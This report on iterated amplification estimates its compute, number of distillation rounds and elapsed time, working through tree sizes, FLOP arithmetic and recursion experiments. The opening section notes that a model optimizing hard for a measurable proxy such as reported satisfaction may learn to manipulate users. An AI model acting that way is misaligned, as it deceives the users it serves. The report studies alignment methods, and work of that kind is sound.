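# What iterated amplification would cost: computation, number of rounds and time needed to reach frontier capability

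## What iterated amplification is and how its cost is counted

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks too hard for any person to demonstrate or judge. A human coordinates several copies of the current model to work out an answer. The model then trains on that answer until it can produce a similar one alone, and the process repeats with copies of the improved model. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sets out the method and tests it on five small algorithmic puzzles.

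Safety was part of the motive for iterated amplification. When nobody can judge the work itself, developers tend to train on something correlated that they can measure, such as the satisfaction users report, and a model that optimizes hard for that measure may learn to manipulate the users. Iterated amplification instead keeps human judgment in the training process. Whether a developer would adopt it depends a good deal on its cost. No one has published a run at the scale of today's strongest models, so any estimate has to come from formulas, small experiments and the costs of comparable projects.

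### One question, one round

Christiano and colleagues give the example of a city choosing between two designs for a transit system. A model could learn to imitate human judgments of which design is better, but those may be poor. It could also learn from how transit systems turn out, but each new data point takes ten years to collect. A human working with several copies of the model could instead ask one copy to compare how useful the designs are, another to compare their total cost, and a third to look for risks. The human would then weigh the three answers and reach a verdict, which involves value judgments about how much risk or expense is acceptable.

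In amplification, several calls to the current model, coordinated by a human or by a model of a human, answer a question better than a single call would. *Capability amplification* (Paul Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano, 2019) gives a small example. A system that cannot say whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water may still know how to measure solubility, how much salt a liter of water will hold (360 grams) and how much sugar (2 kilograms). Three calls and a comparison then answer the question. Christiano and colleagues point out that the copies need not work together efficiently, because the model still has something to learn from ten copies that together do 10% better than one.

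Distillation, the other half of iterated amplification, trains the model to give the amplified system's answers directly, in one call. Without it, keeping the gain would require running the whole amplified system for every question.

A round is one pass of amplification followed by distillation. In the 2018 version, the human coordinator, H, takes a question and writes a first subquestion, which the current model, X, answers. H reads the answer and writes the next subquestion. After a fixed number of subquestions, H writes a final answer. Because human time is scarce, a second model learns from the transcripts to predict H's subquestions and final answers, and then does most of H's work. X is trained on many pairs of original questions and final answers, without the steps in between.

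The stock of questions has to include the subquestions too, so that each round can build on the last. While X learns to compare whole transit designs, it also learns to compare their costs, from a team that split the cost question into construction, maintenance and so on. When a coordinator asks about cost in the next round, X's answer from a single call already reflects that breakdown. At the start X answers at random, so it can learn to answer only the questions H can answer unaided. It then learns to answer questions one step beyond those, and so on.

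In practice, the boundary between rounds can blur. Christiano and colleagues ran all these steps at the same time, so X was trained toward a target that changed as X improved. The copies of X in the team used a running average of X's weights over 1,000 training batches. When training is continuous, a round is only a convenient unit for counting.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero is a precedent for this method. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes how it began with a network that guessed good moves, amplified it with a search that called the network thousands of times, trained the network to predict the results of the search, and repeated. The essay suggests doing the same with a language model by letting it reason at length, then training it to give the final answer without the reasoning. But a transit plan, unlike a game of Go, has no win or loss to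 score it by. In iterated amplification, only the way the coordinator splits questions and combines the replies determines what counts as a good answer.

### The tree and its limit

Subquestions can have subquestions. Forecasting how many people will use a transit system is part of judging its usefulness, and measuring current ridership is part of the forecast. The original question and all the subquestions below it form a tree, in which each node is one call to a model or a human. The branching factor, b, is the number of subquestions at each node, and the depth, D, is the number of levels below the original question.

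Christiano and colleagues' transit outline has a depth of three, and each question it breaks down has two to four subquestions. It lists 27 subquestions in total, even though it doesn't break down the one about risks. Real questions could require much greater depth, and the number of subquestions grows exponentially with depth.

To produce one training answer, iterated amplification runs only k levels of the tree, where k is the number of levels expanded per round. In the 2018 experiments, k was one. The distilled model replaces the levels below. Because it is trained only on questions and answers, the model may also find shortcuts and answer in a way that looks nothing like the tree.

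If the tree went on forever and every node were a human, it would be HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes HCH as the fixed point of the process, where training the model to imitate its own amplified version no longer changes the model. Reaching that point exactly would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. With a finite budget, training can only approximate HCH by imitating a tree of limited depth with limited accuracy.

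### Counting operations

This report compares iterated amplification with the standard route, the two-stage process developers use to make their strongest models today. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, calls this the source of the intelligence that other methods mostly harness. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes successful behavior more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants. One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout. A common recipe generates several rollouts for each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

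Both routes consist of the same two activities, generating text and training on text, so one unit can measure both. That unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. (The similar-looking FLOP/s is a speed, in operations per second.) Two rules of thumb do most of the work:

- Generating a token, which is a word or a piece of one, takes about 2N FLOP.
- Training on a token takes about 6N FLOP.

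N is the number of active parameters, the adjustable numbers that the model uses to process each token. In some models, these are only a fraction of all the parameters.

The 2 arises because the network multiplies each parameter by one number and adds the product to a running sum, which is two operations, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains. The 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Training starts with the same forward calculation, which takes 2N operations, then runs a backward calculation to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many, or 4N.

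These approximations underestimate the computation because they leave out the work a model does to relate each token to the others in its context, which grows with the length of the text. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, that work, as a fraction of 2N, is the context length divided by twelve times the model's width. It hardly matters in the contexts they studied, which were about a thousand tokens long, but for a model 10,000 units wide, a context of 120,000 tokens would double the computation needed to generate each token. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) reports that measured values of the training factor typically range from 5 to 8, rather than being exactly 6. Errors of that size are small compared with the other unknowns in this subject, many of which span a factor of ten.

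Here is the arithmetic for a single training target. Take a model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 1,000 tokens per call.

- One call costs 2 × 10¹¹ × 1,000, or 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP.
- The transit question with its three subquestions takes four calls, counting the coordinator as one, so producing the target costs 8 × 10¹⁴.
- Training on the 1,000-token verdict once costs 6 × 10¹⁴.

The whole thing comes to 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, a little over half of it for production. (Reading a prompt also costs about 2N per token, which this sum ignores.)

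Generating a token takes less computation than training on one, and *sGPO* (Sudalairaj, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference in ordinary reinforcement learning. The model attempted each question eight times before training, to find out which questions it could learn from. This cut total computation by a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, including the trial attempts. Iterated amplification relies on the same difference, since most of what it adds to training is generation.

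### The cost identity

Adding up every target in every round gives the total:

total = starting model + R × (producing targets + training on them)

R is the number of rounds. The two terms in parentheses follow from the rules above:

producing targets = Q × calls per target × v × 2N × T

training on them = Q × E × 6N × S

Q is the number of questions per round, T is the number of tokens generated per call, S is the number of tokens trained on per target, and E is the number of training passes over each target. The system may repeat calls to catch errors, and v is the total number of times it runs each call, so v is one when there are no repeats. In the transit sum, v and E were both one, and T and S were both 1,000.

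The first term, the computation needed to produce the starting model, differs greatly between proposals. Christiano and colleagues started from a model that answered at random, which took almost no computation to produce. The proposal for language models that Forethought describes starts from one that has already been through a vast amount of pretraining. A developer who followed that proposal would need pretraining with or without amplification, so the relevant comparison would be between the computation used by the rounds of amplification and that used by the reinforcement learning they replace.

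The identity covers computation but not people's time. In the 2018 experiments, a hand-written algorithm stood in for H, and the model that imitated it needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to that algorithm, depending on the puzzle. Messier questions would need more queries, and a human would have to answer at least some of them. The identity also covers only training. After training, the distilled model answers in one call, so it uses about as much computation per token as any other model of its size.

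### Three quantities that trade against each other

A cost estimate for iterated amplification has to cover the total computation, the number of rounds and the elapsed time. According to Forethought, one way the method could fail with language models is by taking "too long per step, or too many steps". The three quantities have to be estimated together, because a developer can lower one by raising another.

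The simplest tradeoff is between the number of levels run per round and the number of rounds. Take a tree of depth six with three subquestions at each node, under the generous assumption that each round teaches the model exactly as many levels as the team ran. Running one level at a time takes six rounds and, with the model and answer lengths from the transit sum, 8.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for each question in the stock. Running two levels takes 13 calls per target instead of four, but it halves the number of rounds to three and raises the total by only 14%, to 9.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Running three levels takes two rounds and twice as much computation as running one.

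Time also depends on how much of the work can run in parallel. For a fixed amount of computation, twice the hardware ought to halve the time if the work can be split up, but often it can't. In the solubility example, the questions about salt and sugar can run together, but both have to wait for the answer about how to measure solubility. The longest chain of steps that must run in sequence is called the critical path, and it sets a minimum time that extra chips cannot reduce. Rounds form such a chain because each needs the model that the last one produced, and deeper trees lengthen the chain inside each round. paulfchristiano accepts that the amplified system may take a day to answer a question that the plain model answers in one second.

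A developer can also train a model in fewer steps by using more text at each step, but past a certain batch size the model learns less from the extra text, which wastes computation. Kaplan and colleagues treat that critical batch size as a rough compromise between saving time and saving computation. A developer who wants to finish sooner can exceed it by using more computation overall.

### What would count as affordable

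A useful standard for judging the cost of a training method is what Hubinger calls training competitiveness, meaning whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the method "without completely throwing away that lead". A method could be expensive and still worth using, or fairly cheap but too slow for a company with rivals close behind. Hubinger uses a separate term, performance competitiveness, for how well the finished model does the work people want from advanced AI.

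A convenient measure is overhead, the total cost of a method divided by the cost of reaching the same capability by the standard route. The effect of overhead on a team's lead depends on whether the extra work delays the result. Suppose a team is six months ahead. If it can rent twice the hardware and run the extra work in parallel, an overhead of two in computation costs it money but perhaps no time. If the extra work delays the result by five months, the team keeps one month of its lead. If the delay is seven months, the team loses its lead and the method fails the test, even if the hardware was cheap.

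## How large the tree of subquestions grows, and why training need not build it

Running the whole tree of subquestions for every hard question would take far too much computation, so a trained model replaces almost all of the tree. In theory this avoids an enormous amount of computation, but the reduction depends on what a model can learn to answer in a single call.

### Counting the nodes

The original question is one node. It has b subquestions, each of those has b of its own, and so the level i steps down has b^i nodes. A tree of depth D has

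1 + b + b² + … + b^D = (b^(D+1) − 1)/(b − 1)

nodes in total. To get the right-hand side, multiply the sum by b, which moves every term up one power, and subtract the original sum. Everything cancels except b^(D+1) − 1, and dividing by b − 1 gives the formula.

If each question splits into ten subquestions and the tree goes down twelve levels, it has about 1.1 × 10¹² nodes. With the model from the transit calculation, which has 100 billion active parameters and writes 1,000 tokens per call, each node takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so answering one question takes about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That would be enough computation to produce and train on about 160 billion targets like the transit verdict. People spending 15 minutes on each node would need nearly 140 million working years.

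Like the transit sum, this one leaves out reading. If the nodes pass their full 1,000 tokens upward, reading them roughly doubles the total.

A factor of two hardly matters here, because small changes to the shape of the tree affect the amount of computation far more. Nine-tenths of the nodes are on the bottom level, and one more level would multiply the computation by ten. Splitting each question into twenty subquestions instead of ten would multiply it by almost 4,000. For hard real-world questions, the number of levels and the number of subquestions per question are both guesswork, and the twelve levels here are only an illustration.

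The comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018), a critique that includes Christiano's replies, discuss how finely thinking can be divided. Christiano asked a skeptic whether 100,000 scientists thinking for a week each, one after another, could match one scientist thinking for a year. The skeptic thought they probably could, though that is almost 2,000 years of work instead of one. But he was doubtful about a trillion scientists with ten minutes each, which is roughly the size of the tree above, and suspected that they could succeed only as "human transistors", parts of a machine that none of them understood. Shorter calls reduce the computation per node, but the tree then needs more nodes, and more of the work goes into passing on what earlier nodes found.

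### Distillation as stored computation

Start with a model that can answer the simplest questions in one call, as well as a node on the bottom level would. In the first round, the coordinator and its b calls form a tree of depth one. If distillation is perfect, the new model matches that tree in a single call. In the second round, each reply is therefore as good as a tree of depth one would give, so the team as a whole matches a tree of depth two. After R rounds the model matches a tree of depth R. (A model that starts out answering at random, as in the 2018 experiments, needs one extra round to learn the bottom level.)

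Each target takes b + 1 calls, whichever round it belongs to. The number of calls therefore grows in proportion to R, while the tree that the model imitates grows exponentially. With ten subquestions per node:

| Depth of tree | Calls to run the whole tree once | Calls per question in the stock, over all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,111 | 33 |
| 6 | 1.1 million | 66 |
| 12 | 1.1 trillion | 132 |

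The table makes distillation look a little better than it is, because a training run needs a large stock of questions. At depth twelve, each question in the stock takes about 3.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP over the twelve rounds, including one training pass over each target. The run could therefore use about 6.6 billion questions per round before it took as much computation as answering a single question with the full tree.

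Christiano and colleagues describe methods of this kind as analogs of dynamic programming in which neural networks replace lookup tables. Dynamic programming solves a problem by solving each smaller problem once, storing the answer, and looking it up whenever that smaller problem comes up again. One of their five puzzles shows how much work this can save. The model sees a list of 64 variables. The first eight have fixed values, and each later one is a known function of two earlier ones. To find the value of the last variable, the coordinator asks for the two it depends on, then for the ones those depend on, and so on.

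In the worst case, each variable depends on the two just before it. The tree for the last variable then has about 1.2 trillion nodes but only 58 different questions, so someone could solve it by filling in a table of 58 entries. Christiano and colleagues chose each pair of variables at random, which usually gives a much smaller tree. Even so, they say running their decompositions directly would be inefficient on all five puzzles.

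A network is much more useful than a lookup table because it can answer questions that nobody has put to it before. The table's 58 entries would be useless for a new list or a different function. The model in the experiments had to handle both, so it had to learn a method for working out the answer from the list it was given. But a network's answers are approximate, while a table returns exactly what was stored in it, and later rounds build on the network's mistakes.

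### Does the inefficiency of the tree matter?

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Christiano suggested that a tree could reproduce a flash of creative insight by generating a great many possible solutions and checking each one. A commenter objected that this seemed to mean "giving up on being competitive on speed". The commenter added that many searches rely on a large body of half-finished results, which short-lived workers would have to keep handing over. If each scientist needs a week to absorb the earlier work and is replaced at the end of that week, no new work gets done.

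Christiano replied that the hypothetical amplification process is "not intended to be competitive", and that this is the whole point of the method. Its efficiency affects how many rounds training needs but has little other direct effect. Only a constant number of nodes runs at one time, and the network stands in for the others. The commenter had also worried about branches that need each other's results. Christiano proposed running the entire other branch again as a subcomputation. That could require a ruinous amount of computation if the tree were actually built, but in training it adds only a call to the network.

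Elsewhere in the post, Yudkowsky asked for a slowdown closer to 20-fold than to a millionfold, and Christiano answered that even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed". They were discussing a scheme that trained a million predictors to catch dishonest ones, but his remark applies more widely. So in his view, the imaginary tree may need trillions of times too much computation to build, as long as the training run that imitates it uses less than ten times as much computation as its competitors.

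The node count supports Christiano's argument. But his reply moves the difficulty from running the tree to learning it, and that learning could go wrong in two ways.

Training without building the full tree requires a single model to learn to answer the subquestions at every level. It can't memorize the answers, because the model in the worked example has 100 billion active parameters, about a tenth as many as the tree has nodes. It needs to find patterns that cover many questions, and some subquestions may not have patterns it can learn. They may even be harder than the question they were supposed to help with. For example, a model could probably learn to predict how well a substance dissolves in water from a large set of measurements. A coordinator who knows physics might instead break the question down into simulating the molecules, which the model may be unable to learn to do in one call.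 If it can't, the model would fail on that branch in training, and every question that depends on it would get a poor answer. The full tree would eventually complete the simulation, given enough nodes.

The other problem is that the training questions have to cover the subquestions. Christiano and colleagues point out that the mix of questions also determines how the model divides its capacity. In their puzzles, they could choose a good mix in advance. One puzzle specifies a rearrangement of 64 items and asks where a given item ends up after k repetitions, with k between 2 and 63. The coordinator splits a large k into two halves, so the answers for large k depend on the model getting the small cases right. If every k were equally likely, only about one question in thirty would have a k of 2 or 3. Christiano and colleagues chose the number of binary digits in k first, which raised this to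 one in five.

Nobody can write down such a recipe for transit planning. Christiano and colleagues say that a designer might start with the questions people care about and would then be responsible for building a suitable mix. One way to do this is to add the subquestions that coordinators ask to the stock. But a stock of 6.6 billion questions would cover less than 1% of the nodes in a single twelve-level tree, so the approach can work only if similar subquestions recur in different trees. That seems likely for questions about construction costs and ridership forecasts, which come up in every transit plan. It's less clear for a research problem that depends on thousands of steps nobody has needed before.

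### Running the recursion instead

A system can also keep the tree and skip distillation. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) studies a language model with two extra commands. The "call" command pauses the current work and opens a fresh context for a subproblem. The "return" command closes that context and passes only the answer back to the context that made the call. Calls can nest to any depth, and the paused contexts stay in storage.

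This arrangement needs little memory. If the model works through the twelve-level tree one branch at a time, it never has more than 13 contexts open and attends to only one of them at any moment. Yang and colleagues prove that if each context can hold S tokens and the input fits in one, deep recursion can solve any problem that takes a number of steps exponential in S. A model that writes all its reasoning in one transcript of length S can't solve problems that need much more than S² steps.

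Their proof uses very short questions to describe a very long computation. In one version of the construction, the question is "What is in memory cell j at step i?" The answer depends only on that cell and its two neighbors at step i − 1, so three subquestions are enough. Each context holds the original input and the numbers i and j, and even a number as large as a trillion takes only 40 binary digits to write. Hubinger's *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020) had already proved a similar result for a version of HCH in which people exchange only ordinary questions and answers.

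This construction saves memory, but it can require an enormous amount of work. A computation of 1,000 steps gives a tree that is 1,000 levels deep and triples in size at every level. The tree has more than 10⁴⁷⁷ nodes, but only about a million distinct questions. Yang and colleagues note that repeated subcalls may inflate the number of tokens in this way unless the system stores its results, which their basic model doesn't do.

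Distillation would avoid the repetition but would not reduce the depth. With one level per round, imitating that tree would take 1,000 rounds. Splitting the problem in a better way can greatly reduce the depth. In the rearrangement puzzle, halving k reduces 63 repetitions to one in five levels, whereas removing one repetition at a time would take 62. Whether amplification is practical depends partly on whether coordinators can find decompositions like halving for questions that matter.

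Yang and colleagues also prove that shallow recursion gains little. If depth has a fixed limit, only a fixed number of contexts can be open at once, so the total memory is a multiple of S. A model with a single context that summarizes its work whenever it runs out of room can solve the same problems. Shallow recursion is more powerful than a plain transcript but much less powerful than deep recursion.

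Iterated amplification usually runs one level at a time, but its depth builds up over the rounds. The calls in round ten go to a model that has already trained on the results of nine earlier levels. The theorem about shallow recursion assumes a model that stays the same, so it doesn't directly apply here.

The theorems are a bigger problem for the assumption of perfect distillation. The final model has to answer in one call. If its size is fixed and the length of its transcript is polynomial in the length of the input (limited by a fixed power of it), the model can solve only problems that take polynomial time. Deep recursion can solve problems that provably take longer, and on those problems no such model can match the tree on every input.

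Deep recursion can solve hard problems such as Go on boards of unlimited size. Go also suggests that this limit may not matter much in practice, since AlphaGo Zero's network learned to imitate a search and became extremely strong without playing perfectly. The theorems cover the worst case over inputs of every size, so they are of little use in predicting how well a model could learn to judge transit plans.

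Yang and colleagues tested recursion on two small tasks. One was a logic puzzle in which the model has to decide whether a set of statements can all be true together. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to assume that one variable is true or false, call itself on the simplified puzzle, and try the opposite if that failed. The model got 98% of easy puzzles right, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones, where guessing would score 50%. It had seen no hard puzzles in training. Several much larger models, with no special training for the task, scored at most 88%, 65% and 53%. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of recursion from the effect of the training.

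The other test, on a four-by-four Go board, was fairer. Yang and colleagues trained the same tiny network in three ways, all on the same searches by an exact solver. One version wrote everything in a single transcript, one erased old reasoning and kept summaries, and one used recursion.

| | Single transcript | Summaries | Recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the full search on new positions | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
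| Reproduced searches longer than those in training | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
| Named the right result | 96.9% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Named the right result with a valid proof | 81.6% | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| Largest context, in tokens | 16,356 | 595 | 54 |

Recursion kept the context very short, which also reduces the computation needed to generate each token. But in both tasks the total number of tokens grew rapidly with the size of the problem, as expected from the number of nodes.

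The rows about the right result show that the single-transcript model nearly always named it, but for about one position in six it did so without a valid proof. Yang and colleagues think models can sometimes reach the right result through shortcuts, because there are only two possible answers and the board is small. Distillation needs shortcuts of some kind, because one call can't repeat all the work of a large tree. It isn't clear whether good shortcuts exist for questions with long, complicated answers.

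Yang and colleagues also suggest using smaller models for routine subtasks. In the twelve-level tree, using a model a tenth of the size for the bottom level would cut the computation by about 80%, but answering one question would still take 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Capping the tree with a budget

Limiting the number of calls controls the amount of computation more directly. Ought, a research organization that studied how to divide reasoning into small pieces, describes a way to do this in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. Every question comes with a budget of calls. When a worker asks a subquestion, they decide how much of their remaining budget it may use. The reply includes the number of calls used, and the system deducts that number from the worker's budget. With an unlimited budget, the result is HCH.

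Suppose the coordinator of the transit question has a budget of 1,000 calls and uses one of them itself. It allows 400 for comparing the usefulness of the two designs, but the comparison uses only 250. The coordinator then has 749 left for costs and risks, and can use most of them on risks if the first answer mentioned an unstable riverbank.

Limiting a question to a million calls caps its computation at 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP with the model used above, about a millionth of what the twelve-level tree requires. Dividing the calls evenly among ten subquestions at each level allows five full levels and not quite a sixth. An uneven split can go much deeper where needed, but the coordinator has to guess which subquestions are hard before seeing the answers. It can guess better by asking them one at a time and adjusting as it goes, but then the subquestions can't run in parallel.

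Ought lists other ways to get more out of a limited number of calls. The system can store every reply and reuse it when the same question comes up again. It can put off answering a subquestion until another part of the work needs the answer. It can also start with an empty answer and improve it in small steps, redoing only the parts of the tree that a change affects.

Storing replies works much better if the questions hide details that don't matter. Ought gives the example of multiplying 351 by 5,019. If the worker sees only "multiply the first number by the second" and decides how to proceed without looking at either number, the system can reuse that decision for any other pair. An ordinary table can then handle some new questions, as a network can, but without approximating. Someone has to decide what to hide, though, which is much easier in arithmetic than in transit planning.

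Budgets can also be useful in training, where they limit the calls made for each target. With ten subquestions per node, one full level takes 11 calls and two full levels take 111. A budget of 31 would cover the first level and a second level under the two hardest subquestions.

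## How many rounds of distillation are needed

The number of rounds needed depends on how much the model learns in each one. A developer can estimate the number from the depth of the tree or from the gain in capability per round. Under generous assumptions, both methods give between three and a dozen rounds. AlphaGo Zero probably went through hundreds, but its rounds were small, and Go is much easier to learn from than transit planning.

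### Counting by depth

If each round teaches the model exactly the k levels that the team ran, a tree of depth D takes R = D/k rounds. For the tree with ten subquestions per node and twelve levels, the options look like this:

| Levels per round (k) | Rounds | Calls per target | Calls per question in the stock, over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 11 | 132 |
| 2 | 6 | 111 | 666 |
| 3 | 4 | 1,111 | 4,444 |
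| 4 | 3 | 11,111 | 33,333 |

Six rounds take five times as many calls as twelve, and four rounds take 34 times as many as twelve. The computation per question rises from the earlier 3.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP with six rounds and 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP with four.

In the earlier example with three subquestions per node, running two levels at a time instead of one added only 14% to the total. Saving rounds takes much more computation here because each extra level multiplies the calls per target by roughly the branching factor. If every node had two subquestions, the first three rows would come to 36, 42 and 60 calls. A developer whose questions split into a few large parts can therefore save rounds with little extra computation.

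Deep runs also produce intermediate answers that the developer can train on. A three-level run with ten subquestions per node contains 100 nodes that combine one level of answers, ten that combine two levels and one that combines all three. If the developer trains on all 111 of those answers, each target averages only ten calls. But 100 of them are no better than answers from a one-level round, so they help only if the developer needed those questions in the stock anyway.

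The formula also assumes that the model can learn k levels in one round. With three levels, one call has to match the work of 1,111 calls. If the model learns to do only part of that work, the next round starts from a weaker model, and the total number of rounds rises above D/k.

### Does shallow training carry over to deeper trees?

The number of rounds could also be lower than D/k, if a model trained on shallow trees could handle deeper ones without more training. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, tested something close to this, using the "call" and "return" commands from their earlier work on recursion. The task was to evaluate nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit at each step. (The answer is 7.)

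Two versions of the same six-layer network were trained on the same worked solutions. One read the whole transcript so far, while the other read only the subproblem it was working on. In the first test, training examples were at most 595 tokens long, and the test problems went well past that length.

| Length of test problem, relative to the training limit | Correct, reading only the subproblem | Correct, reading the whole transcript |
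|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

With ten possible digits, guessing would score about 10%. A second test limited training to ten levels of recursion and extended evaluation past 22. The version that read only the subproblem stayed accurate, while the other got steadily worse.

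A subproblem looks the same wherever it sits in the tree, so a model given only the subproblem should answer it the same way at level 20 as at level 5. A model given the whole transcript can learn patterns that happen to hold in training. To check this, Yang and colleagues built training problems in which the value one of the deep calls returned always matched the final answer. The whole-transcript model scored 100% on such problems. When they broke the match, its score fell to 7%, and it gave the deep call's value as its answer 93% of the time. The model given only the subproblem scored 87%.

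A coordinator trained to imitate H on shallow trees might still split questions well on deeper ones, because it sees only one question and its replies. That would save human time and make it easier to run several levels per round.

It doesn't help the distilled model, X, very much. The recursive system answered 22-level problems by running all 22 levels. X has to answer in one call, and these experiments are no evidence that a model trained to compress ten levels into one call can compress 22. The arithmetic problems also came with exact steps to imitate, and the accuracy guarantee that Yang and colleagues prove covers only subproblems that appeared in training. For most questions, D/k still looks like the minimum number of rounds.

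### Counting by capability

Nobody knows how deep the tree for a hard research question is, so it may be easier to count in units of capability. Toby Ord's essay for Forethought gives a rule of thumb for models that improve their answers with extra inference, meaning computation spent on answering rather than on training:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of inference

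Ten times more inference is thus worth about five times more pretraining, and a hundred times more is worth about 25 times. The rule covers only the first half of a round. Distillation then passes on some fraction f of the gain to the next model. If the amplified system uses r times as much inference as a single call, reaching a gain of G orders of magnitude takes

R = G / (0.7 × log₁₀ r × f)

rounds, rounded up. For a gain of three orders, equivalent to a thousand times more pretraining, this gives:

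| Inference per target, relative to one call | Rounds if distillation keeps everything | Rounds if it keeps 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5 | 15 |
| 100 times | 3 | 8 |
| 1,000 times | 2 | 5 |

As with depth, using fewer rounds takes more computation. Five rounds that each use ten times the inference of a single call take the equivalent of 50 calls per question, while two rounds at a thousand times take 2,000.

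The two ways of counting are closely related, because each level of a tree with ten subquestions per node adds about one order of magnitude of inference. A gain equivalent to three orders of magnitude of pretraining needs 4.3 orders of inference, so it takes five one-level rounds, as in the first row of the table. But the same rule would make the twelve-level tree equivalent to 8.4 orders of magnitude of pretraining, and no experiment comes close to supporting that.

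### Where the 0.7 comes from

Forethought bases the rule on two sources, which together suggest that using 10 times more inference compute is often worth as much as using about 3 to 10 times more pretraining compute.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far training can replace search in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, then varied how many positions they could search before each move, from one to 512. On the 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training allowed about 15 times less search for the same strength of play, down to a single position. Ten times more search was therefore worth about 0.85 orders of magnitude more training. Jones had expected extra search to need much less computation than the training it replaced. His explanation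 for the near parity is that extra search has to improve only the move at hand, while training has to improve play in every position.

The second source is a 2023 survey of techniques by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their estimates of each technique's limits. The last column here is the first figure divided by the second.

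| Technique | Training saved, at most (orders of magnitude) | Extra inference used | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search in games | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Many attempts, cheap to check | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Many attempts, expensive to check | 1 | 1.45 | 0.7 |

A transit plan takes a lot of work to check, so the third row is the closest match, and its exchange rate is the same as Ord's. But that technique stops helping after about 28 times more inference (1.45 orders of magnitude), so the example with a hundred times more inference exceeds the limit. If each round can gain at most one order of magnitude, a gain of three takes at least three rounds, or at least ten if distillation keeps only 30% of each round's gain.

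Mathematics and programming allow much larger gains per round. If a computer can check every attempt, the second row allows a gain of three orders of magnitude in a single round, but this would take a million attempts per question and a model that could learn everything those attempts revealed.

A more recent check covers modern reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared models on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that models trained with ten times as much computation reached with 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes this as a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, in line with Ord's rule. But the ratio is about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, which is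 close to the exchange rate Jones found in Hex. The comparison also counts tokens rather than operations, and a smaller model uses less computation per token.

Epoch AI now uses an exchange rate of around 1, "though with substantial uncertainty". This uncertainty doesn't affect the number of rounds much. With a hundred times more inference and perfect distillation, a rate of 0.5 gives three rounds and a rate of 1 gives two. The fraction that distillation keeps matters more, and the rule doesn't estimate it.

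### Where the rule fails

Extra inference eventually stops helping. In every half-year period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off past some number of tokens, and some models that used more did worse. Epoch AI estimates that even a combination of techniques usually works only over a few orders of magnitude of extra inference. Tree search loses all its value as a model approaches perfect play, because it can no longer find better moves.

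The exchange rate also varies between tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much computation as the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench. Harder benchmarks tended to favor the larger model. An average rate could therefore be badly wrong for the long, difficult questions that amplification is supposed to handle.

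The multi-round estimate also depends on whether a model that can make good use of at most 28 times more inference can, after distillation, make good use of 28 times more again. If it can, the gains add up from round to round; otherwise, the process stalls after the first. Ruiloba Portilla found that models with more training scored higher at every token budget, and that newer models could usually use more tokens before levelling off. That is mildly encouraging, but those models had improved through every kind of training, and nobody outside the companies can tell whether any of it involved repeated amplification and distillation. Go provides a more direct test.

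### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero started from random play and was given only the rules of Go. For any position, its network produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. To choose a move in training, the program ran 1,600 simulations. Each one followed promising moves until it reached a position the search hadn't examined, evaluated that position with the network, and updated the estimates for the moves that led there. The program favored the moves the simulations had visited most. It then trained the network to predict those visits and the winner of the game.

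Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, report two runs.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Length | about 3 days | about 40 days |
| Size of network | 20 blocks | 40 blocks |
| Games played against itself | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Training steps, with 2,048 positions each | 700,000 | 3.1 million |

The first run overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, after 36 hours. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0.

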